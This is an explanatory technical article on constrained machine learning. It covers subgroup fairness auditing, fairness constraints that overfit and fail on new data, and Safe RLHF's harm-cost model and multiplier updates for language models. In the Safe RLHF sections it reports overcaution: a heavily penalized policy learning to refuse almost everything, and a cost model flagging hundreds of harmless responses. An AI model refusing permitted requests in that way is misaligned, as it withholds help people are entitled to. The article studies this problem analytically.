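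To check a classifier, an auditor has to find the subgroup with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the familiar learning problem of predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the lender approves half of all applicants, a subgroup with a weighted gap of w gives a rule that predicts the decisions correctly with probability ½ + 2w. In the table above, women in group b make up a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 points too low, so w is 0.125. Predicting refusal for them and approval for everyone else is therefore right 75% of the time.

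Because auditing is equivalent to this kind of learning problem, it is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple families of rules, and no known auditor is both fast and always reliable. But developers routinely solve similar problems well enough with ordinary learning algorithms, and they can use the same algorithms as auditors. If such an auditor finds a subgroup, developers can easily confirm it by counting. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the algorithm may have missed the worst subgroup.

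The auditor can also replace the multiplier player during training. In each round, it looks for the subgroup that the current mixture of classifiers treats worst. The learner then trains against the subgroups found so far, so the program never has to list them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of this game reaches an approximate solution in a polynomial number of rounds if both players can solve their learning problems exactly. Their experiments use a simpler version that converges only in the limit, with linear regression in place of the exact solvers.

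The same researchers tested this version on four data sets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2019). Classifiers trained with the method of Agarwal and colleagues to be fair only on each protected attribute separately still treated some subgroups very unequally. Training with the auditor made classifiers much fairer to subgroups, with a mild loss of accuracy. Because the auditor in these tests was a heuristic, the true unfairness of both sets of classifiers could be higher than measured.

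## Fairness constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

Suppose a lender trains a classifier under the four-fifths rule, and the lower group's approval rate in the training data is exactly 80% of the higher group's, the minimum allowed. This is common because a higher ratio would reduce accuracy. Chance alone will then put the true ratio below 80% about half the time. In practice it falls short more often, because training selected this model partly for how well it met the limit on those particular people. Constraint generalization is the problem of whether a constraint that holds on the training data also holds on new data.

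One remedy is to enforce the constraint on held-out data. Two studies tried this and got different results, but they used the held-out data differently, so their findings may not conflict. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used it to set the multipliers and found that this usually helped. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used it to change the network's weights and found that this made deep networks less fair.

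### Setting only the multipliers on held-out data

Developers routinely use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the strength of regularization. Cotter and colleagues treat the multipliers as settings of this kind. They split the data in two and use the proxy-Lagrangian from the previous section, but each player now averages over a different half:

$$L_{\text{model}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{training half}} \Big[\lambda_0 \ell_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tilde{\ell}_i\Big], \qquad L_{\text{mult}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{validation half}} \Big[\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i\Big].$$

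Here ℓ₀ is the loss for one person, ℓᵢ is that person's contribution to the violation of constraint i, and ℓ̃ᵢ is its smooth proxy. Suppose the limit on a gap is 5 points, and the current model's gap is 4 points on the training half and 7 on the validation half. The ordinary method would lower the multiplier, because the training data satisfy the constraint. The two-dataset method would raise it until the validation gap falls to 5 points, by which time the training gap may be only 2.

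To see why the size of the model drops out of the bound, suppose that the multiplier player must choose from a finite grid of settings, and that the learner always returns the same model for the same setting. The training half then determines one model for each point on the grid before the program looks at the validation half. The validation data only select among these candidates. It makes no difference whether each candidate has ten weights or ten million. What matters is the number of candidates, because with more of them it is likelier that one looks fair on the validation half by luck. Each constraint adds a dimension to the grid, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of constraints m. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows roughly in proportion to m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation on new data differs from the violation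 on the validation half by less than

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(10b/\varepsilon) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{val}}}},$$

where R is the range of the constraint losses ℓᵢ, b is the largest size that any of the losses can have, and ε is the accuracy of the optimization. If R and b are 1 and both ε and δ are 0.05, four constraints and 16,280 validation examples give a bound of 2.8 points. Eight constraints raise it to 3.8 points. With four constraints and only 2,055 examples, it is 8 points. Group size still matters, as it did for the exponentiated-gradient reduction, because R is larger when a constraint concerns a small group.

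The corresponding bound for a method that uses one data set contains a measure of how flexible the model is. For a network that can memorize its training data, that measure can be so large that the bound becomes useless.

The two-dataset bound guarantees only that the validation half gives a reliable measurement of the violation, not that the violation is small. A guarantee of a small violation again requires that some model satisfy the proxy constraints with a margin, which must now exceed the possible sampling errors on both halves. The error on the training half depends on the model's flexibility, so model size matters again. With a very flexible network, the multiplier player may be unable to remove a violation, but the developer would see it in the validation results.

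### What the split gained and what it cost

Cotter and colleagues prove their results for idealized algorithms, but for their main experiments they used a simpler one, Algorithm 3, which updates the weights and multipliers together in small steps and has no guarantee. They compared it with a version that gives the whole training set to both players, so both versions had the same total amount of data. On Adult and COMPAS, they used networks with 50 hidden units, more than the tasks need, because such networks overfit. The table gives the test error and then the worst test violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

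| Data set | Constraints | Unconstrained | Both players use all the data | Each player uses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 8 | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
| Adult | 4 | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |
| Matching business listings | 19 | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |

The problem is clearest on COMPAS. Even without constraints, the network exceeded its limit by only 0.4 points on the training data, so the ordinary method had almost nothing to correct. On the test data, that method exceeded the limit by 3.8 points, barely better than with no constraint. With separate halves, the violation fell to 0.4 points.

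The tradeoff was higher error on three of the four data sets, by 1.3 points on Adult and about 2.5 on the other two. Some increase is unavoidable because the weights are trained on half as many examples. The comparison does not include the simpler remedy of training on all the data with a stricter limit. A developer who did this would have to guess how much stricter to make the limit, whereas the two-dataset method determines this from the validation half.

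Splitting the data did not help on the earlier business-matching task, where the model decides whether two descriptions refer to the same business, with recall limits for 16 countries. The validation half had only 5,780 examples to cover all 19 constraints. Under the same assumptions as before, the bound is 9.6 points, so the theory guarantees little. The method also failed to satisfy the constraints on the validation half, where the worst violation was 4 points. The model was a lattice, which interpolates between values in a table, and it had nearly the same error on training and test data, so there was less overfitting to fix. Splitting the data did not help Algorithm 4, a variant based on the ordinary Lagrangian, either, and raised its error from 23.2% to 26.7%.

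A test on artificial data suggests that the split is most useful for flexible models. The classifier had to separate two overlapping clusters of points while correctly identifying at least 97% of the points in one cluster. The split's advantage was smallest for a linear model and grew as the network went from 5 hidden units to 100. Even the largest network was tiny compared with those typically used for image recognition.

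### Deep networks trained on X-rays and faces

Cherepanova and colleagues worked with much larger models. They trained a 121-layer network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and tried to make it equally good for men and women. In place of adjustable multipliers, they used penalties with a fixed weight α. The simplest one compares the average loss for the two sexes:

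$$\text{loss} + \alpha\,\big|\text{loss}_{\text{men}} - \text{loss}_{\text{women}}\big|.$$

Two other penalties use the predicted probabilities to approximate equalized odds and demographic parity. The table gives the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions. For the last three rows, the program computed the penalty on the validation images.

| Training method | Gap on training images | Gap on validation images | Gap on test images |
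|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty, held-out | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Parity penalty, held-out | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Equal-loss penalty, held-out | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |

Without any penalty, the network already had an AUC of about 0.95 for both sexes on the training images, so a penalty on those images had little gap to reduce, as with the COMPAS network. On the test images, two of the penalties produced larger gaps between the sexes than training without a penalty. The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap, but it widened the differences between age groups for the condition where it helped most, an example of fairness gerrymandering.

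The test set is too small to support much of this. It has 234 images, about 105 of them of women. If 20 of those women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.06. Because the reported figure is an average of absolute differences, random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. A network that performed equally well for both sexes could easily show an average gap of 0.05 or more. On the validation set, which has roughly 44,700 images, no method's gap exceeds 0.011. Radiologists labeled the test images, so a difference in labeling may explain part of the discrepancy between the two sets. Still, the X-ray results are better evidence that the penalties achieved little than that they did harm.

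The face recognition experiments are more convincing because the test set has 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who did not appear in training. An 18-layer network without a penalty identified 93.2% of the men's photographs and 88.6% of the women's, a gap of 4.6 points. With an equal-loss penalty, the gap on the training data went from 3 points in favor of men to half a point in favor of women, but the test gap fell only to 4.3 points. Doubling the penalty reduced training accuracy to about a third and left a test gap of 4 points.

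Cherepanova and colleagues also trained a 152-layer network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The gap shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data, but grew from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of people who were not in it. Held-out data that resemble the training data too closely can therefore make a failed constraint look successful.

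### Why the held-out penalty failed

When Cherepanova and colleagues applied the penalties to held-out images instead, the test gap for X-rays was larger than without a penalty in all three cases. For faces, they set aside 10% of the training images for the penalty, and the test gap rose from 4.8 points to 6 at one penalty weight but fell to 4.3 at a lower one. They concluded that the network had overfitted the penalty on the held-out images.

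This can happen because the penalty is a single number and the network can adjust millions of weights to reduce it. Suppose the held-out data include 1,000 men with an average loss of 0.30 and 1,000 women with an average loss of 0.40. The network can close the gap by raising its loss by 2 on each of 50 men whose images have an unusual feature it can detect. The held-out penalty falls to zero, but the predictions for new patients hardly change. The held-out images have in effect become training data, because the program used them to adjust the weights.

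In the method of Cotter and colleagues, the held-out data have no such influence. On COMPAS, all of the network's roughly 1,700 weights were fitted to the training half. The validation half set only the balance between the loss and the four constraints, and helped choose which saved models to include in the final mixture. A multiplier can increase the weight on a whole constraint, but not on 50 particular people.

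The choice of proxy also differed. Cherepanova and colleagues infer that their penalties were poor proxies for equal AUC, because the AUC gap was slightly larger with a penalty than without one, even on the validation images used for the penalties. In the 2018 experiments, the multiplier player counted actual decisions, so the multiplier would have risen if a proxy had failed to reduce the real violation.

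The two studies are therefore compatible, but the two-dataset method might not have worked on the X-ray network. The multiplier increases the penalty for violations on the training half. If the network fits that half so well that it shows no violations, a larger penalty has little effect. The COMPAS network in the 2018 study still misclassified 15% of its training half, so it could still show violations there for the multiplier to penalize.

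### Retraining only the last layer

Another option is to let the fairness penalty change only a small part of the network. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) train a network normally, then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. They retrain that layer with a fairness penalty on data with equal numbers from each group.

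Mao and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The network had to recognize blond hair, and the protected attribute was gender. Fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network can do well overall by treating blond hair as a female trait. Before building the method, they checked whether an ordinarily trained network had learned anything better. Its accuracy on the worst-served group was only 27%. They then cut the hair out of the photographs, pasted it onto a gray background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. On the remaining hair-only images, accuracy for the worst-served group was 86%. The network already had usable features for hair color, and the main problem was how the last layer combined them.

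The next table shows the results with an equalized-odds penalty, averaged over 20 runs. The gap is the difference between men and women in the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Method | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no penalty, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
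| Last layer, no penalty, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty, unbalanced data | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, with penalty, balanced data | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

Training the whole network gave perfect fairness on the training data but a gap of 50 points on new data. Retraining the last layer with both the penalty and balanced data cut the test gap to about 11 points, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. The test set contains only 180 blond men, but a 39-point improvement is far too large to be a sampling error. On UTKFace, a second face dataset where the task was to tell whether someone was over 35, the same combination reduced the test gap from 14 points to less than 3, while the penalty without balanced data left it at 14.

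Mao and colleagues also tried retraining other blocks of layers, some with far more weights than the last layer, and found that retraining any block except the input layer could overcome the overfitting. Retraining the block just after the input usually worked best. These results don't fit the explanation that retraining the last layer works because it has so few weights, about a thousand of the network's 11 million.

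Better-balanced data may explain more of the improvement. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied the method without fairness penalties, measuring accuracy on the worst-served group. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, with the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. When both stages had the same balance, holding out data gained nothing, although earlier work had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when both sets are equally unbalanced. On four standard benchmarks with their usual group ratios, retraining without any balancing also brought no reliable improvement.

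Retraining is still useful because a developer needs group labels only for a small balanced set, not the whole training set. But if a lender has very few examples from one group, freezing most of the network does not remove the need to collect more.

### Balanced batches and wider margins

Newer experiments confirm that networks overfit fairness constraints and suggest that imbalance is a cause. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the COMPAS and Adult datasets with several fairness penalties. Demographic parity was always worse on new data than on the training data, especially with few training examples. Compared with training without a penalty, some penalties slightly reduced this difference, but others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

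Their theory bounds the difference using two quantities. One is how much the trained model reveals about the individuals in its training data, which is high for a model that memorizes. The other is

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the groups are equal. It is about 0.0016 for two groups of 1,250, and about 0.0025 for groups of 500 and 2,000.

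Laakom and colleagues therefore tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples and gender as the protected attribute, the test gap fell from 0.026 to 0.003 with one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 with another. With a third, it fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. The theory doesn't fully explain the large reductions, because balanced batches repeat the minority examples more often without adding new ones. Part of the benefit may come from training itself, since a batch with only a few women gives a very noisy estimate of the gap.

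Another method, FIFA, leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, observe that a network's predictions are less reliable on new data when its margins are small, where the margin is the lead of the correct class's score over the next best. In their bound, a class with n examples and margin γ contributes a term proportional to 1/(γ√n). Widening the margin for one class narrows it for the other. The best compromise makes each margin proportional to n^(−1/4), so a class with a sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin. FIFA replaces n with an adjusted size that also reflects the subgroups within the class, and adds an extra margin δ for the smaller subgroup:

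$$\Delta_{y,a} = \frac{C}{\tilde{n}_y^{1/4}} + \delta_{y,a}.$$

During training, the program subtracts Δ from the score of the correct class, so the network has to score that class above the others by a wider margin on the examples most at risk. After training, the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group.

Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. On CelebA, the ordinary reduction with grid search and a tolerance of 0.01 violated equalized odds by 6.7 points in training and 20.3 on the test data. Adding FIFA lowered the test violation to 2.8 points. A simpler version that uses only the size of each class lowered it to 5.4, so most of the improvement didn't require subgroup margins. The gains were smaller with logistic regression and the exponentiated-gradient version. At the same tolerance, the test violation fell from 6.7 points to 2.8 on Adult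 and hardly changed on the Dutch census data.

These figures probably overstate FIFA's advantage, because Deng and colleagues reported the settings that performed best on the test data, and FIFA has more settings to tune than the ordinary reduction. On Adult, FIFA's fairness violation was 7.9 points in training but 2.8 on the test data. Better generalization would bring those two figures closer together, so the low test result looks partly like luck. On CelebA, FIFA kept its advantage when they repeated the training 20 times with the chosen settings, and the advantage is large enough that choosing settings on the test data is unlikely to account for all of it.

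Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there is still no standard, widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints. Whichever method a developer uses, the final check of whether the constraints hold requires data that was not used to fit the weights, set the multipliers or choose between versions of the model.

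## Safe RLHF and its limit on harmfulness cost

In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, a constrained training method for language models. They describe it as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, where agents such as robots maximize reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. Safe RLHF has the same two players as the fairness methods. Those methods can count how many people a classifier approves, but Safe RLHF has to estimate harm with a second neural network, so it starts with the labels that train this network.

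### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Annotators first checked each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A harmful question with a good refusal counts as safe because the label covers the whole exchange. The annotators then ranked several responses to the same prompt separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness.

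In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released data that an overlapping team had collected in this way. The larger version has about 334,000 safety labels and 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels, but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Chance would give about 50% in each case, so the yes-or-no safety labels are much more reliable than the comparisons.

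Dai and colleagues report 69% agreement on helpfulness and 67% on safety when annotators judged them separately, but 62% when they gave one overall preference. Combining the two judgments had a larger effect on training. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare fine-tuned models with the original model. GPT-4 rated the Safe RLHF model better than the original on helpfulness in 86% of cases and on harmlessness in 83%, compared with 65% and 69% for a model trained on combined preferences.

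### A cost score with a zero point

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here y_w is the more harmful of two responses, and s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first part trains the network to give the more harmful response the higher score. The second part trains it to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero.

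Both parts follow the Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues treat each safety label as a comparison with an imagined response that scores zero, on the border between safe and harmful. A score of 2 then means an 88% chance of a harmful label, and a score of −3 means a 95% chance of a safe one.

The rankings matter even though annotators agreed on them less often. Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and kept the rest of the constrained algorithm. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original on harmlessness in 65% of cases when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and in 59% when it was their average. The figure for Safe RLHF was 83%, so a moving multiplier achieves much less with a poor measure of harm.

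Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each of three rounds. For evaluation, they also trained a "unified" pair on data from all rounds. The table shows the models' accuracy on test data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which response is more helpful | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Cost model: which response is more harmful | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
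| Cost model: safe or harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The drop in the last row after round 1 is probably due to harder examples. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that had worked, such as requests to play a bigoted character or to list the advantages of something harmful.

### From every response to the average

The constraint that Dai and colleagues wanted was strict:

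$$c(x,y)\le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y.$$

They replaced it because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every possible response. Taken literally, no language model could satisfy it, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of words. The replacement limits the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

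Safe RLHF sets the limit τ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The paper describes the limit as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely, because very low scores on some prompts can offset high scores on others.

### The alternating updates

In each step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the two networks score them. The model player then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to shift probability toward responses with a high value of r − λc. To keep each update small, PPO with the settings used here stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than 10% in the favored direction.

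The program then updates the multiplier, using a moving average ĉ of recent costs. An appendix gives the rule in logarithms:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k(\hat c_k-\tau), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k\,e^{\alpha\lambda_k(\hat c_k-\tau)}.$$

The update is multiplicative, like the exponentiated-gradient update, but has an extra λ in the exponent. This factor appears because the program takes an ordinary gradient step on ln λ, and the derivative of λ(ĉ − τ) with respect to ln λ is λ(ĉ − τ).

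This makes the speed of the update depend on the multiplier's current size. Suppose that α is 0.01, as in the first round, and that the average cost is 2 points above the limit. If λ is 1, Safe RLHF and a plain exponentiated-gradient update both raise it by 2% per step. If λ is 0.1, the plain update still raises it by 2%, but Safe RLHF raises it by only 0.2%. Getting from 0.1 back to 1 takes about 115 steps with the plain update and about 450 with Safe RLHF. Above 1, Safe RLHF is faster than the plain update, and the multiplier's growth accelerates for as long as the violation persists. The published rule has no equivalent of the cap B in the fairness reduction. Dai and colleagues write that the multiplier quickly reflects any change in harm, but after a long safe period it would be small and therefore respond slowly.

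They also split the KL penalty between the reward and the cost. The model player therefore maximizes

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}[c]+\tfrac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\tau\Big),$$

divided by 1 + λ so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. The KL term is never negative, so the model player works with a slightly stricter constraint than the multiplier player, who looks only at the cost. Although Dai and colleagues present the method as an ordinary Lagrangian, this is a mild case of the proxy-Lagrangian, in which the two players use different versions of the same constraint.

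### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, that share fell to 2.45%.

The model also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues converted pairwise judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The last column shows the share of comparisons that the final model should win against Alpaca-7B, based on each Elo gain.

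| Goal | Judge | Elo gain | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |

In the third round, the model was already well below its harmfulness limit, and training mostly raised helpfulness while holding harmlessness steady. A constraint should work this way, because going further below the limit earns no credit.

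The fall to 2.45% can't be credited to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new prompts, annotations, and reward and cost models, and any method might have improved with them. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so part of it tested the model on kinds of attack that the researchers had already trained it to resist. The human labels were still essential, because nobody could have confirmed a rate as low as 2.45% with a cost model that misclassifies about one response in seven.

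### Can a moving multiplier beat every fixed one?

Dai and colleagues found that Safe RLHF worked better than training on the reward r − νc with ν fixed at any of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100.

In theory, this advantage should disappear if the grid contains the right weight. At a saddle point, the constrained optimum is a best response to a particular multiplier, λ*. In the fairness reduction and the cosine problem, several best responses can tie, and the optimum may be a mixture of them. In RLHF, the KL penalty is strictly convex, so only one policy is a best response to λ*. A developer who knew λ* could fix it from the start, run ordinary RLHF to the end and get the same policy.

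The grid had only four weights between 0.5 and 5, so it could easily have missed λ*. But a missing weight would explain only a different trade-off between reward and cost. If a policy truly maximizes reward minus weighted cost, less the KL penalty, then any policy with both a higher reward and a lower cost must be further from the reference model, or it would score higher on the objective that the first policy maximizes. Dai and colleagues' account suggests that Safe RLHF did better on both goals than the policies trained with weights of 1 and 2. If so, the gaps in the grid are not the whole explanation.

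Training dynamics may be part of the explanation. PPO ran for a few passes over the prompts and may have stopped well short of the optimum for each fixed weight, in which case the result depends on the path training took. A policy penalized heavily from the first step may learn to refuse almost everything, and then it rarely produces the helpful answers it would need to learn from. A moving multiplier decreases once the average cost is below the limit.

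The KL penalty may also have differed. It grows with 1 + λ in Safe RLHF, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such adjustment, so at a weight of 100 the penalty would do little to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the cost model. Finally, GPT-4 judged the results, and its judgments may not match the scores that training optimized. A single comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

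Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a much finer grid, though on simulated robots. For each of eight tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, spaced by a factor of about 1.2. They compared the best fixed multiplier for a given cost limit with two automatic updates, and none of the three was consistently best. On a task called Circle, with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed multiplier achieved a higher return at a lower cost than the standard gradient update (a return of 45.2 and a cost of 4.8, against 41.8 and 19.9).

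The gradient update was better at meeting tight limits. With a limit of 10 on four navigation tasks, its average cost was between 7.8 and 9.6, while the chosen fixed multipliers exceeded the limit on two tasks. So the main advantage of a moving multiplier seems to be finding a suitable weight in one run. Spoor and colleagues needed 25 runs to map each task, not counting repeats with different random seeds, and few developers could afford that many for a large language model.

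A multiplier that changes during training can also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update responds to the sum of past violations. The multiplier therefore keeps rising until the violation has ended, by which time it is often too high. It then falls too far, and the agent breaks the limit again. They damped these swings by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change, neither of which Safe RLHF uses.

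### Safe RLHF and the fairness reduction, part by part

| Part | Exponentiated-gradient reduction | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Group rates, counted from decisions | Average score from a cost model |
| Model player | Trains a new classifier to the optimum | Takes small PPO steps from the current policy |
| Multiplier update | Exponential, with a cap | Exponential, with an extra λ and no stated cap |
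| Data | The same labeled people in every round | New responses from the current policy |
| Stopping rule | Measured gap between the players | A fixed number of passes |
| Result | A mixture of classifiers | The final policy |

The argument for mixing carries over best. The expected cost of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[c]=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c(x,y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities π(y | x), just as an approval rate is linear in the probabilities of a randomized classifier. Take one policy with an average reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and another with a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. A system that uses the first for two-thirds of its responses and the second for the rest has a reward of 3 and a cost of exactly 0. The KL penalty is convex, so the mixture's penalty is no larger than the weighted average of the two. Over the set of all possible policies there is therefore no duality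 gap, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

Mixing policies is also easier to accept here than in lending. A mixture of policies is itself a probability distribution over responses, and users already expect a chatbot to word its answer differently each time. It is harder to say whether a chatbot should help one person and refuse the next with the same request, but the same question arises with ordinary sampling. The argument's weak point is that developers adjust a network's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. The problem is not convex in the parameters, so the absence of a duality gap holds only approximately, for networks flexible enough to come close to any policy.

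Replacing the best response with PPO loses more. Agarwal and colleagues' proof and stopping rule both rely on an exact best response. For a language model, each best response would take a complete RLHF run at fixed multipliers. Dai and colleagues instead stopped after three or four passes over the prompts and did not bound how far the policy was from a saddle point.

The reduction and Safe RLHF can fail in different ways because they use different data. In the reduction, the applicants and their true outcomes stay the same in every round, so a flexible classifier may memorize them. Safe RLHF measures the constraint on newly written responses that no person has judged. The policy therefore has no labels to memorize, but it can drift toward responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Anthropic's experiment with two reward models, described in the first section, shows the same kind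 of drift for reward. Dai and colleagues countered it by collecting new labels and retraining the cost model between rounds, which the fairness methods never had to do.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the last iterate was unreliable in the fairness experiments. Safe RLHF keeps only the last iterate, since serving a mixture would mean storing several large networks. Without a guarantee for the final policy, the best evidence is a direct test of the model that people will use, which the crowdworkers' labels provided for the evaluation prompts. The next section covers methods that do have such guarantees.

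### How reliable is the zero point?

The effect of a constraint depends on the cost model's zero point, while the effect of a fixed weight doesn't. If the model overstates every cost by 2 points, a fixed weight lowers every response's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But with a limit of −3, the policy has to reach a true average cost of −5, and it will probably refuse more than the developer intended. This problem is specific to learned measures of harm, because an approval rate has no arbitrary offset.

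Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report errors of this kind. They collected Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the responses safe, while their own classifier marked 786 safe. Human experts confirmed 714 of those 786, so the cost model must have flagged more than 600 harmless responses. They attribute these errors to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. In one example, it flagged a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts containing such words with harmful ones, the cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, against 0.91 for their classifier.

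These figures are hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, or with their finding that most of the final model's responses scored below zero. Different prompts or a different version of the cost model may explain some of the difference. Pandit and colleagues also created the data set that the test prompts came from and trained their classifier on similar material. XSTest is a fairer comparison because neither group trained on it, and the difference there was just as large.

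Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They argue that five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response above zero because it is less safe than the others. That would be true if each label counted once. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published averages over pairs, so a response in four comparisons has its label counted four times. If the least safe of five safe responses has risen to a score of zero while the others are below, each comparison pushes its score up with a force of less than ½, and the label counted with that comparison pushes it down with a force of ½. If training could adjust every score freely, no safe response would end up above zero. The errors must then come from the network's limited ability to generalize, or from labels and prompts unlike those it saw in training.

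Pandit and colleagues also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big).$$

This penalty differs from the fixed weights in the earlier comparison because it gives no credit for a cost below the limit, and it can succeed where fixed weights fail. In the cosine problem, adding λ max(0, sin x − ½) to the loss puts the minimum exactly at the constrained solution for any λ above about 1.73. By their theorem, a large enough λ keeps the violation small because the penalty can't exceed the most the policy could gain in reward. The same reasoning applies to the cap B in the reduction. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment.

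The resulting model won 54% of human comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, using 1,172 prompts and counting ties as half a win. Both the cost model and the penalty were new, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

### What researchers and developers use now

Researchers still often build on Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's constrained objective and released reward and cost models to test a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, several successors replace the limit on average cost with a stronger condition, and another, SafeDPO, solves the constrained problem by supervised learning.

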